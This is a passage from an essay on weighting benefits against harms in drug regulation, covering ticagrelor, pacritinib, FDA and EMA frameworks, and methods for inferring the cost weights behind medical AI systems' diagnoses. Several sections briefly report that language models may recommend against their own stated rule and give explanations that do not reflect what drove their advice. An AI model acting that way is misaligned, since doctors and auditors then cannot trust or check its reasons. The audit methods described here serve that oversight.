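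Lackey, Garnett and Senatore (2021) described the analysis in *Circulation*. Armstrong (2021) quotes and criticises their account in an editorial in the same issue, *Extending the Product Label for Ticagrelor*. The analysis covered six outcomes: cardiovascular death, heart attack, ischaemic stroke, fatal bleeding, intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and other major bleeding. The team used data from the trial to score ticagrelor and placebo on each outcome. The experts judged how much of one outcome they would trade for another, and the team derived relative weights from their answers. The experts disagreed substantially, especially about stroke and intracranial haemorrhage.

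A second example shows how much that disagreement could matter. It uses EMA's three-year estimates and invented weights, assumes no change in deaths, and ignores any overlap between strokes and intracranial haemorrhages.

| Outcome | Change per 1,000 patients | Weight per event | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 7 fewer | 1 | +7 |
| Stroke | 4 fewer | 2 | +8 |
| Intracranial haemorrhage | 4 more | 2 | −8 |
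| Other major bleed | 11 more | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| Total | | | +1.5 |

If the weight for an intracranial haemorrhage rises from 2 to 3, the total falls to −2.5 and placebo becomes the better choice. A weight of 3 would be plausible. *Net Clinical Benefit of Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* notes that the classic formula for weighing treatments in atrial fibrillation gives an intracranial haemorrhage 1.5 times the weight of a clot-related event, based on the death and disability each causes. With stroke weighted at 2, that ratio gives a haemorrhage weight of 3.

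The factual dispute about deaths could change the result more than the dispute about the weight of a haemorrhage. EMA's estimates show three more cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patients on ticagrelor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At a weight of 5 per death, those three deaths would subtract 15 points and outweigh everything else in the table. FDA's team concluded that the drug's true effect on cardiovascular death was "at worst neutral", partly because ticagrelor had reduced such deaths in an earlier trial of patients at much higher risk. Armstrong replies that one could equally draw the opposite conclusion for the lower-risk patients in THEMIS, who benefited less than expected.

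Armstrong also objects that the analysis left out minor and moderate bleeds, which can lower a patient's quality of life and lead them to stop treatment. Leaving an outcome out gives it a weight of zero. The six outcomes also excluded breathlessness, which affected 21.4% of patients on ticagrelor and 7.3% on placebo, or 141 more in every 1,000. In the first illustration, with a bleed counted as half an ischaemic event, the drug's net gain was worth two ischaemic events per 1,000 patients. The extra cases of breathlessness would cancel that gain if each counted as about a seventieth of an ischaemic event. With this many cases, even a tiny weight affects the result, so arguing that breathlessness matters little beside a stroke would not be enough to justify leaving it out.

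Eggers and colleagues report that the analysis and the discussion around it led reviewers to re-examine some key uncertainties and "ultimately supported a more confident approval decision". In May 2020, FDA approved the new use for people with coronary artery disease at high risk of a first heart attack or stroke. The approved use does not require diabetes, although every patient in the trial had it. FDA might have approved the new use without the exercise, and the analysts credit it only with adding confidence.

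Reviewers assigned the weights after the trial results were available, when anyone who knew the results could work out roughly which weights would favour the drug. These accounts contain no evidence that a reviewer chose weights for that reason, but only fixing them beforehand can rule it out. Armstrong recommends that FDA specify the importance of outcomes in advance and discuss it more publicly with clinicians, companies and patients.

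Others who assessed the same trial disagreed with FDA. The trial's investigators concluded that the balance was unfavourable, since treating 138 patients for three years prevented one ischaemic event and treating 93 caused one major bleed. EMA called the balance negative, and the company withdrew its application in March 2021. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Brilinta* estimates that treating 1,000 patients for three years prevents seven deaths, heart attacks or strokes and causes 11 major bleeds, a balance the agency considered unfavourable. Health Canada did approve the drug for patients who had previously had a procedure to open a coronary artery. In that group, it estimated that treatment prevented 12 events and caused eight major bleeds, with no increase in fatal or intracranial bleeding.

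If those were the only effects that mattered, Health Canada's two conclusions would be consistent with counting a bleed as anywhere between 0.64 (7/11) and 1.5 (12/8) ischaemic events. FDA's broader approval would be consistent only with a weight below about two thirds. The regulators may therefore have valued the outcomes differently, but they also disagreed about the statistics. EMA thought the better result in patients with a previous procedure could be due to chance, while Health Canada relied on it. If the regulators had published their weights, readers could have told the two disagreements apart.

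### Where the weights come from

The ticagrelor weights came from regulators and their colleagues. Sara Eggers, who directed FDA's decision support staff, and her colleagues list two other sources: published utility values for health states and studies of patient preferences. In Technology and Society's *Benefit–Risk Assessment in the Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (2026), Eggers asks whether to give more weight to the perspective of the regulator, who is responsible for public health, or the patient, who lives with the outcome. The MCDA formula accepts weights from either, so using it does not settle that question.

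To obtain weights from patients, researchers often use a discrete choice experiment, a survey that infers weights from repeated choices between described options. Suppose treatment A carries an 8% risk of an ischaemic event and a 3% risk of a major bleed, and treatment B carries risks of 9% and 1%. A patient who picks A accepts two extra percentage points of bleeding to avoid one point of ischaemic risk, so for that patient a bleed counts at most half as much. A single answer gives only this limit. The survey therefore repeats the question with different numbers, and the researchers fit a model such as

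$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}, \qquad V = -(\beta_I x_I + \beta_B x_B)$$

where $x_I$ and $x_B$ are the two risks in percentage points. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_I$ is how much a bleed counts relative to an ischaemic event. If the best fit is $\beta_I = 0.5$ and $\beta_B = 0.3$, a bleed counts for 0.6 of an ischaemic event, and the model expects about 48% of patients to choose A. A weight of 0.6 would favour ticagrelor in the first illustration, but only just. It is also an average, and many individual patients could fall on the other side of two thirds.

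Analysts who do not want to commit to one set of weights can use stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random from ranges people consider reasonable and counts how often each option wins. Suppose a bleed in the first illustration could count for anything from zero to one ischaemic event, with every value equally likely. Ticagrelor then wins in two thirds of the draws, or in 47% with EMA's three-year estimates. If the group agrees that a bleed counts for at least half an ischaemic event, ticagrelor wins in only a third of the draws with the original figures.

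SMAA shows how much a recommendation depends on disputed values, though someone still has to choose the ranges and say how likely each value is. The study of atrial appendage occlusion recommends something similar for published research, with results reported unweighted, weighted and across the plausible range of weights, rather than as a single definitive number. Its reasoning applies to analysts who avoid weights, since a simple count of events treats a non-fatal bleed as equal to a death.

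### Two objections to the arithmetic

Adding up weighted effects assumes, sometimes wrongly, that each effect has the same importance whatever the level of the others. A bleed may be far worse for someone already disabled by a stroke, and a fall in risk from 2% to zero may bring more relief than a fall from 10% to 8%. Totals can also hide how harms are distributed among patients. The THEMIS percentages do not show how often one patient had both a bleed and an ischaemic event. The biostatistician Scott Evans instead ranks each patient's overall result, or gives it partial credit, before comparing the treatments, so a patient who had both a stroke and a bleed counts as a single bad result.

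Decision analysts can meet part of this objection within MCDA. They can adjust a value scale so that the last two percentage points count for more, or treat a stroke followed by a bleed as a separate outcome with its own weight. They can also divide a broad outcome such as stroke. Armstrong points out that strokes range from brief weakness in an arm to lasting paralysis of half the body, and would welcome "weighting within the weights". Each refinement makes more work for the people who supply the numbers. Ranking whole patients also requires value judgements, because someone has to decide whether surviving a disabling stroke ranks above or below surviving several bleeds, and assigning partial credit is another way of setting weights.

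The other objection is that the weights may depend on how people are asked for them. Few people already have a figure for how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke, so they work one out when a facilitator asks, and a different question might produce a different figure. In the tuberculosis study by Jacobs and colleagues, one group's stated threshold shifted when it repeated the same exercise. Angelis and Phillips agree that participants construct their values during the process, but they see this as an advantage because exploring the model helps people find out what they think. They add that people who weigh effects without a model are also prone to biases, and that structured questions to a group can reduce those biases.

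That reply is convincing where the result is robust. If a vaccine leads by 20 points under every proposed weight, it hardly matters that the experts settled on their figures that afternoon. But in the ticagrelor illustration, a weight of 0.6 favours the drug and 0.7 favours placebo, and a group could easily shift by that much from one session to the next. Angelis and Phillips recommend full models mainly for drugs with many effects and for cases where assessors disagree, and in some of those cases the result will be close. The analysis can then identify which weight decides the result, but the group will still have to argue about that weight.

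Chisholm and colleagues call the method auditable because any interested person can review each step. They also note that its inputs belong to the group and that nobody can attribute them to an individual participant. This may encourage candour in the meeting, but it also means a reader who disputes a weight cannot ask the person who proposed it for a reason.

### Use in practice

Regulators had doubts about the method well before the ticagrelor review. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy and FDA held a workshop in October 2017 because it was unclear how to adapt quantitative methods to drug review or how to use their findings (Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy, 2020). FDA's framework for new drugs remains qualitative, with numerical weighing as an optional addition.

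Companies have also used explicit weights selectively. *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment* (Smith, van Til and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with staff at 20 drug and device companies. Fifteen of the companies had used methods with explicit weights, mostly for a small number of products, and many interviewees were unsure what the methods added. One said that such an analysis had "overridden" the safety department's concerns about a product that regulators later approved. The concerns may have been exaggerated, but the remark shows why outsiders need to see the weights, since a company can use a numerical score to win an argument as well as to examine one.

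The FDA team that did this work, the Decision Support and Analysis Staff, stopped operating in April 2025 as part of an agency reorganisation. Eggers and colleagues hope it will return, and think FDA could readily recreate it from the remaining tools and worked examples. They also stress that reviewers had to trust that decision analysis would not take away their autonomy, and a new team would have to earn that trust again.

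### What an AI system would need

To apply this method to an AI system, a developer would have to publish the criteria (including which outcomes they exclude), the weights, and the rule that combines them into a recommendation. The system would also have to report its estimate of each outcome for the individual patient. An outsider could then recalculate the advice.

A system might have a published rule to recommend ticagrelor when the expected fall in ischaemic events is larger than half the expected rise in major bleeds. For one patient, it estimates that the drug would lower ischaemic risk by 1.2 percentage points and raise bleeding risk by 1.5. Because 1.2 is more than half of 1.5, the system should recommend the drug. For a healthier patient, it estimates a benefit of 0.5 points and the same rise in bleeding, so it should not recommend the drug. If it recommends the drug to both patients,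 an inspector can tell, without knowing how the model works, that it has broken its rule.

Swing weights are poorly suited to being set in advance because they hold only for the outcome ranges in one decision. A developer could instead publish a weight for each type of event, such as counting a major bleed as half an ischaemic event, and use those weights wherever the outcomes appear. The weights would still need checking in new settings, because a "major bleed" in a trial of ticagrelor may be milder, on average, than one after brain surgery.

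The work looks manageable for common decisions. In 2010 and 2011 EMA tested full models on five drugs, and each took four to six experts no more than six hours, according to Angelis and Phillips. At 30 hours of expert time per decision, setting weights for 1,000 common medical decisions would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years for one person. Gathering the evidence would probably take longer still, but a large AI company could afford both. A chatbot that answers any medical question will still meet many decisions that nobody has modelled. For those, the developer would need to apply a general rule or admit that no published weighting applies.

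The advice also has to come from the published rule. In a conventional program, engineers can write the formula into the code so that it calculates the recommendation from the estimates. An LLM can state the formula correctly and then recommend something else. A developer could prevent this by using the formula to calculate the recommendation and the LLM only to estimate the risks and explain the result, but this would give up much of the flexibility that makes an LLM useful. Alternatively, the developer could give the LLM the weights and rely on it to apply them, which works only if its decisions follow those weights.

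## The case for structured judgement and measured outcomes

The FDA and EMA decide on nearly all drugs without numerical weights. Their staff set out the evidence and their reasons under fixed headings, then judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Other sceptics of weights care less about the reasoning and would judge a medical AI system as doctors judge a drug, by how patients fare in trials.

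### FDA's framework

Since 2015, reviewers in FDA's main drug centre have completed a summary table called the Benefit-Risk Framework. The agency designed it by studying difficult past decisions and interviewing the staff involved, so its rows follow how reviewers already reasoned.

The first row, on the condition, covers how severe the disease is and which of its effects matter most to patients. The second, on current treatments, covers how well existing options work and which patients they don't help. These two rows affect how much harm reviewers will tolerate. FDA may accept more risk when patients have no alternative, and it accepts less in a preventive drug for healthy people. The third row, on benefit, records the size and duration of the drug's effect and whether the trial measured something patients care about. The fourth row, on risk, covers how severe, frequent and reversible the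 harms are, and whether warnings, monitoring or restricted distribution could reduce them. An overall conclusion combines the four rows.

Each row has two columns. "Evidence and Uncertainties" holds the facts and the gaps in them, and "Conclusions and Reasons" holds what the reviewers conclude from them. Eggers and colleagues describe this as a division between scientific facts and value-laden judgements. The division is imperfect because the second column also includes reviewers' opinions of how strong a trial was, which is partly a question of fact.

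Pacritinib, a drug for myelofibrosis, was a difficult case. Myelofibrosis is a rare disorder in which scar tissue builds up in the bone marrow and the spleen swells. The completed framework takes up about four of the more than 220 pages in FDA's *Integrated Review*. The table below condenses the case under the framework's headings, and its right-hand column paraphrases what the terms of the approval imply.

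| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Severe anaemia, enlarged spleen, early death; often low platelets, which raise the risk of bleeding | Serious enough to justify substantial risk |
| Current treatments | Trials of the established drug, ruxolitinib, excluded patients with platelets below 50,000 per microlitre | These patients lack a good option |
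| Benefit | Spleen shrank by at least 35% in 9 of 31 patients on pacritinib and 1 of 32 on other treatment; the trial stopped early and missed one of its main goals | Enough for accelerated approval, with a further trial to confirm the benefit |
| Risks and their management | Bleeding and major cardiac events were the main concerns | Acceptable in this group, with warnings and rules for adjusting the dose |
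| Overall | | Benefits outweigh risks when platelets are below 50,000 |

The company had asked for approval in all patients with intermediate- or high-risk disease. FDA approved pacritinib in 2022 only for those with very low platelets, the group for whom the second row shows an unmet need. A reader can follow that reasoning without numerical weights. But the table doesn't show how many spleen responses would make up for one cardiac event. The drug produced about 26 more responses per 100 patients than other treatment. If it had caused twice as many cardiac events, a reader could not tell from the table whether FDA would still have approved it.

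### EMA's steps and effects table

EMA works from a checklist called PrOACT-URL, whose letters *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa, the Southern African Development Community Collaborative Medicines* spells out. In practice, each step is a question for the assessors:

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Problem | What is the decision, and for which patients? |
| Objectives | Which good and bad effects matter? |
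| Alternatives | What are the options, including other treatments or none? |
| Consequences | How does each option perform on each effect? |
| Trade-offs | Do the good effects outweigh the bad? |
| Uncertainty | How could gaps in the evidence change that balance? |
| Risk attitudes | How much risk is acceptable here, and to whom? |
| Linked decisions | Does the decision fit with earlier ones, and what will it mean for later ones? |

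The answers on consequences go into an effects table, which lists a drug's main favourable and unfavourable effects with their sizes and uncertainties. The European Medicines Agency assessed pacritinib in 2016 under the brand name Enpaxiq, using an earlier trial. The effects table in its *Assessment report Enpaxiq* (2017) has one completed row, which shows that the spleen shrank by at least 35% in 42 of 220 patients on pacritinib (19.1%) and 5 of 107 on other treatment (4.7%). According to a note, 17% of the comparison group had withdrawn early for reasons other than worsening disease or side effects, which may have exaggerated the difference.

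The four rows below it cover harms: low platelets, bleeding, cardiac events and heart rhythm disturbance. The assessors left all four blank, although the accompanying text describes fatal bleeds and more deaths among patients on the drug. They were still sending questions to the company, which may explain the gaps. A reader can easily notice an empty row but could miss the same omission in 80 pages of prose.

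The report also has a heading for the importance of the effects, where a weighting would go. The assessors wrote a single sentence under it, saying that the trial's main measures were relevant. They concluded that the overall balance was negative.

EMA was considering a broader group of patients and had less evidence than FDA did when it later approved the drug, so the different decisions do not show that the two agencies valued the effects differently. EMA's assessors did doubt that the drug was safe for patients with low platelets, the group for which FDA later approved it. The written reasons reveal these differences, but we cannot tell from them whether EMA would have agreed with FDA given the 2022 evidence.

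### FDA's reasons for not using a formula

FDA explained its choice of method in *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013). Its first reason was that numerical weights require many judgements that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". It also feared that a complex model would hide those judgements from people trying to understand a decision. And it thought such models were best suited to yes-or-no decisions, but many of its own decisions come with conditions.

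The first reason is weak, because reviewers who avoid numbers still have to make the same debatable judgements. The strength of the second reason depends on the model, because readers can easily dispute a single weight, but few could follow dozens of scores and value scales.

The manufacturer of the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri withdrew it in 2005 after doctors linked it to a rare and often fatal brain disease. The next year patients told an FDA advisory committee that they would accept the risk, and the agency let the drug return under a restricted distribution programme. A formula does not rule out conditional decisions like this one, since an analyst could have scored "return with restrictions" as an option. But someone would still have had to devise the restrictions first and estimate how well they would work.

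FDA's most persuasive example is a new drug that works about as well as existing ones but has somewhat worse side effects. Two experts could agree on every trial result and still disagree about the drug. One might want it available for patients whom the other drugs fail, while the other might want proof that it works in those patients. A model that compared average scores would rank the new drug last unless someone had included the value of having another option. Reviewers who write out their reasons can add a consideration that nobody listed at the start. When they disagree, the summary is supposed to record the dispute and how the agency settled it.

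FDA has since become more open to quantitative analysis. In its 2023 guidance, FDA says that such analysis may help with complex trade-offs, though it informs a decision and does not determine it.

US regulations also require a company's application to discuss why the drug's benefits exceed its risks. The international guideline M4E(R2), which regulators and industry revised together in 2016, sets out how to present that discussion. FDA suggests including the size of each effect in absolute and relative terms, its clinical importance, the statistical uncertainty, and any differences between the trial and ordinary use. FDA leaves the method of weighing to the company. A company can therefore meet these expectations without stating how many of one event it would trade for another.

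### How well the written reasons work

FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018) reports that an outside contractor evaluated the framework on 43 applications and interviewed 104 FDA staff. Three quarters of those interviewed said the framework had some value for organising their thinking or documenting their recommendation. In one check, an FDA expert who had not seen the completed frameworks wrote mock versions from the detailed reviews, and these closely matched the originals. This shows that the completed frameworks summarised the reviews faithfully, but the check could not show whether either document contained the considerations that had actually influenced the reviewers.

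Critics say the framework leaves out the most important part. The Niskanen Center (2017), a think tank, accepted that FDA's approach was systematic but argued the standards behind its approvals remained unclear. *Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* examined an FDA summary review and found no record of the relative importance of each benefit and risk.

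Even from many decisions, outsiders can infer only upper limits on the weight FDA gives a harm, because FDA does not publish its reviews of drugs it has not approved. Each published approval shows only that the harms did not outweigh the benefits. By contrast, Health Canada's favourable and unfavourable conclusions on ticagrelor together gave an upper and a lower limit for the weight of a bleed.

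### Judging the system by its outcomes

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should care more about whether an AI system performs reliably at a defined task than about whether anyone can explain its workings. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium without a settled account of why it helps. London was arguing against the demand for explainable AI, but his argument also applies to benefit-risk weightings. If patients do better with a system than without it, a hospital has good reason to use it, however it weighs benefits against risks.

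A trial also measures what inspecting the software could not reveal, such as whether doctors ignore a well-designed alert or patients decline the treatment it suggests. And when one option is better on every outcome that matters, it comes out ahead under any set of positive weights, so nobody needs to choose the weights.

The Swedish MASAI trial came close to that. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and required 44% fewer readings. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, many of which an earlier reading might have caught, were no more common with AI. False alarms were about as common in both groups.

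Even here, the verdict depends on value judgements. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, and screening harms a woman who is treated for one of those. The investigators also had to decide beforehand how large an increase in cancers between screening rounds would be unacceptable, because the trial aimed to show that AI stayed below that limit. That limit reflects their judgement of how much extra risk to patients is worth accepting to save radiologists' time.

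### The weights inside a trial endpoint

Trials often combine several bad outcomes into one main measure, called a composite endpoint, and count the patients who have any of them. This gives each included outcome a weight of one and every excluded outcome a weight of zero. In the ticagrelor trial, for example, a cardiovascular death counted the same as a mild heart attack.

A hypothetical trial shows how much this can matter. Suppose a hospital compares usual care with an AI system that advises when to send patients home. The figures are per 1,000 patients, and no patient has more than one event.

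| Within 30 days | Usual care | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Heart attack | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Emergency readmission | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| Composite | 120 | 104 | −16 |

The AI system reduces the composite endpoint of deaths and readmissions by 13%, with four more deaths and 20 fewer readmissions. It is therefore better only if a death counts for less than five readmissions. Few people would give a death so little weight, but the investigators counted a death and a readmission equally when they defined the endpoint.

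Choosing a single outcome does not avoid the problem. The earlier pacritinib trial met its main goal of shrinking the spleen, but the EMA saw signs that patients on the drug were dying sooner. The goal also had a cut-off, so a patient whose spleen shrank by 36% counted as a success but one whose spleen shrank by 34% did not. Measuring only survival would have left out the discomfort of an enlarged spleen, just as the sepsis system's reward left out everything except death.

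Defenders of trials can reply that these weights are at least public. Investigators normally define the main endpoint in a protocol before they see any results, and anyone can object to it. Investigators can also report each outcome separately and let readers apply their own weights. Both replies are good, but someone still has to weight the measured outcomes to settle a mixed result.

General medical chatbots are also hard to test in trials. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 35,000 patients in each group to show that a system reduces the rate of serious harm from 1.0% to 0.8%. A chatbot advises on thousands of different decisions, and its developer may replace the model before a trial of its advice on even one decision has finished. Trials are much better suited to a system with one stable task, such as reading mammograms.

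### If an AI system wrote the reasons

An LLM could fill in FDA's table for an individual patient in seconds. This would have some value even if nobody trusted the model's explanation of its own reasoning. A doctor could check the left-hand column against the medical record and the published evidence, and might notice that the model had overlooked an alternative treatment or a common side effect.

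The right-hand column is harder to use. When a human reviewer writes that a bleeding risk is acceptable because patients have no other treatment, colleagues can ask whether it would still be acceptable if a second drug became available. The reviewer's superiors can overrule the argument, and the official who signs the decision is accountable for it. FDA also planned to build a library of completed frameworks as precedents, so a reviewer who accepts a risk in one drug can expect to explain rejecting the same risk in the next.

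People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment described by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. Human reviewers therefore have an advantage mainly because an institution can hold them to what they have written, and less because they know their own reasons.

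An LLM can answer follow-up questions, but its answers are newly generated text, and both they and the original rationale may not describe what produced the recommendation. The model also faces no consequences if its reasons turn out to be false. A hospital could make a doctor responsible for the advice by requiring them to sign the rationale. But the doctor would be vouching that the argument is good without knowing whether the model had used it to reach the recommendation.

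An outsider can still test some of the stated reasons. Suppose a model advises against a biopsy for a man with a 15% risk of high-grade prostate cancer, and its output lists his severe heart disease as the decisive reason. The outsider can submit the same case without the heart disease. If the model still advises against a biopsy, the heart disease was not decisive. If it now recommends one, the heart disease did affect the advice, but the test does not show how much weight the model gives to a missed cancer.

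## The case for inferring weights from an AI system's choices

The outsider can measure that weight by leaving the heart disease in the record and changing the man's stated risk of cancer. Suppose the model advises monitoring at 5%, 10% and 15%, and first recommends a biopsy at 20%. That pattern is consistent with treating a missed cancer as between four and six times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The result doesn't depend on the reasons the model gives or the policy its developer has published. Supporters of this approach argue that the weighting that matters is the one that explains a system's decisions, because those decisions affect patients, who may never see the policy.

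Economists have inferred the preferences of shoppers and commuters from their choices for decades. The approach is practical for medical AI because the developer need not disclose a training label, a rubric or a system prompt. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, give another reason for preferring choices to stated values. They cite research in which language models' actions conflicted with their stated values, and similar findings about physicians, whose stated ethical priorities often differ from their bedside decisions.

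A revealed weight cannot settle what the weight should be, but it lets a hospital have that argument about the software it actually uses.

### The identification problem

Most medical records contain symptoms and test results but no stated risk, so the model has to form its own estimate. Its choice then depends on two things the outsider cannot see. Rearranged, the threshold rule is to act when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > 1.$$

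A decision to act shows only that the odds of disease multiplied by the cost ratio is greater than one. Many combinations of believed odds and cost ratio meet that condition.

Collecting more decisions does not solve the problem. One system might estimate every man's odds of cancer correctly and treat a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another might estimate twice the correct odds and treat a missed cancer as 4.5 times as bad. Multiplying the odds by the weight gives the same result for each man, so the two systems always give the same advice, and an auditor could not tell them apart even with a million recommendations. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning that more than one set of values fits the data equally well.

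If a hospital thinks that both systems recommend too many biopsies, it should change the cost ratio in the first and correct the risk estimates in the second. Lowering the cost ratio in the second system would also reduce biopsies, but the system would still give patients risk estimates that are too high.

Economists have met the same problem when studying doctors. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes the usual reasoning, which attributed differences between experts' decisions to differences in their preferences. Chan and colleagues instead studied radiologists' decisions as two steps. A radiologist first judges how likely pneumonia is, and the accuracy of that judgment depends on skill. The radiologist then weighs how harmful each of the two possible errors would be.

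The study could separate the steps, at least partly, because the hospitals assigned patients to radiologists more or less at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of patients. If radiologists had differed only in how much they feared missing a case, those who diagnosed pneumonia most often should have missed the fewest cases. Instead, they tended to miss more, which points to differences in skill. Chan and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can produce highly misleading results. They also found that policies to improve skill would work better than a uniform guideline on when to diagnose, which an analyst who blamed preferences alone would have missed.

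Unlike these economists, someone studying an AI system can query the system for its probability on every case, as often as necessary and at little cost.

### Fitting cost ratios to diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues built their method on that option. They gave each model a short description of a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a particular condition. In a separate request, they gave the same description and asked whether the model could decide, and then what it would decide if it had to. Declining to decide counted as a deferral.

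The researchers used four diagnostic tasks. The first was structural heart disease, with data from more than 100,000 patient encounters at Columbia University Medical Center, and the second was diabetes or prediabetes, with data from a large US health survey. The other two were fever in children and colic in crying infants, for which clinicians had specified how symptoms relate to the condition. Each task came with a statistical model that gave a reference probability for every patient. The AI models were OpenAI's GPT-5, run at both high and minimal reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The researchers needed no access to the models' internals and spent roughly $10,000 on usage fees.

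The method assumes that a model weighs the three costs in the loss function described earlier. Suppose a missed case costs 4, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.3. Three patients would then produce these expected losses:

| Probability of disease | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.30 | Defer |
| 80% | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.30 | Diagnose |

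With these weights, the best choice is to rule out the disease when its probability is below 7.5% (0.3/4), diagnose it above 70% (1 − 0.3), and defer in between.

An analyst has to work backward from the choices to the costs, and two switching points are enough to recover both cost ratios. If a model switches from ruling out to deferring at a probability of 7.5%, and from deferring to diagnosing at 70%, the upper switch gives a deferral cost of 1 − 0.70 = 0.3 relative to a false alarm. The lower switch then gives a missed-case cost of 0.3/0.075 = 4 on the same scale.

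Real models do not switch so cleanly. A model may defer on one patient at 30% and diagnose another at 28%. Yamin and colleagues allow for this with a multinomial logit model, which extends the formula for discrete choice experiments to three options. The probability of choosing action $a$, which has an expected loss of $L_a$, is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L_a}}{e^{-L_{\text{diagnose}}}+e^{-L_{\text{rule out}}}+e^{-L_{\text{defer}}}}.$$

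The action with the lowest expected loss is the most likely choice, but the others remain possible. For the patient at 30%, the formula gives a 48% chance of deferral, 32% of a diagnosis and 20% of ruling out the disease. A computer then searches for the three costs that make the model's actual decisions, taken together, most probable.

Multiplying all three costs by ten leaves the switching points at 7.5% and 70%, but raises the chance of deferral for the patient at 30% from 48% to 98%. The overall size of the costs therefore reflects how consistently a model makes the choice with the lowest expected loss, so Yamin and colleagues report the costs of a missed case and a deferral as ratios to the cost of a false alarm.

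### Models that almost always defer

With the plain decision prompt, several fitted deferral costs were close to zero because the models deferred on nearly every patient in some tasks. Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a weighting that penalises diagnostic errors so heavily that the models defer by default. A hospital would want to know that before using such a model for triage, where each deferral means another test or appointment.

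Constant deferral also hides the ratio people most want to know, how heavily the model weights a missed case relative to a false alarm. Suppose patients' probabilities of having the condition range from 10% to 80%, and the model gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a deferral a weight of 0.01. Deferral is then the best choice for every patient if a missed case has a weight above 0.1, so the model would make the same decisions whether that weight was 0.2 or 1,000. An auditor could learn more from the model's answers when it has to choose yes or no, because those answers switch at a single probability.

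The inferred penalty for deferral may be low partly because of how the questions were worded. The model had to say whether it could make a decision, and answering no had no consequence. A doctor who defers, by contrast, has to arrange a test or see the patient again.

The forced answer has a similar weakness because the prompt asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition, and many people take "likely" to mean a probability above 50%. A model that interprets the word this way will switch from no to yes at 50%, and an analyst will infer that it weights the two errors equally. Yet the same model might recommend a heart scan for anyone with a 10% risk of structural heart disease. Asking whether to order the scan would be closer to a clinical decision and would give the two errors consequences that a model could weigh.

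### Whether the stated probability is the real one

The fitted ratios also depend on the probabilities the models give. Yamin and colleagues treat each elicited probability as a stand-in for what the model believes, and they tested how much errors in it would change the ratios. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical fitted ratio by at most 2.5%. Using the average of five answers to the same question changed it by less than 2%.

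Those tests deal with random errors, which largely cancel out over many patients, but a consistent bias does not cancel out. Suppose a model switches from no to yes at a reported probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The analyst will infer a cost ratio of four, but if the model actually decides as though the odds were 1 to 2, the correct ratio is two.

Another of their tests compares a model's decisions with the patients' true condition. Among patients to whom the model gives a 20% probability, its decisions should be unrelated to who is ill if that figure captures everything the model has picked up from the descriptions. If it diagnoses the ill patients more often, it is using information that the stated probability leaves out. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability both with a plain question and with one that also listed the negative consequences of each error. The plain question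 did better on this test for GPT-5 at both settings and for DeepSeek-R1, so they used it in their main analysis.

The test can detect missing information but not a uniform bias. A model that doubles every patient's odds would pass, because it still ranks the patients in the same order and loses no information about them. Asking for probabilities therefore reduces the identification problem but does not eliminate it.

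The analyst could instead put a known probability in the prompt, as in the example of the man with heart disease. This would work if the model accepted the figure and otherwise behaved as before. But the models in this study deferred less when the prompt contained a probability, so adding it appears to have changed the weighting the analyst was trying to measure.

### Weights on ethical principles

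Many medical decisions can't be judged by whether a diagnosis was correct. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues designed the VALUEPRISM method for decisions where reasonable doctors disagree because they hold different values. It infers how much weight a model gives to four principles widely used in medical ethics. Autonomy means letting patients decide about their own care, and beneficence means doing what is best for them. Nonmaleficence means not causing harm that a doctor could foresee, and justice means fair treatment and a fair division of resources.

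VALUEPRISM consists of 50 written dilemmas, each with two possible recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. She might survive with a lasting disability, and her parents want every treatment. The options are to place a new central line and continue ventilation, or to remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the medical literature. Of 287 drafts that passed automated checks, 110 went to physicians, who rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. The rejected drafts included cases that depended more on clinical evidence than on values, so researchers could have learned little about values from the choices made in them.

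Each recommendation has a tag for each principle, recording whether it promotes the principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting the tags of the second recommendation from those of the first gives a value-difference vector, a list of four numbers that describes the trade-off. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. The tags for the hold in this table are the published ones, and those for discharge are illustrative:

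| Principle | Hold | Discharge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Justice | −1 | 0 | −1 |

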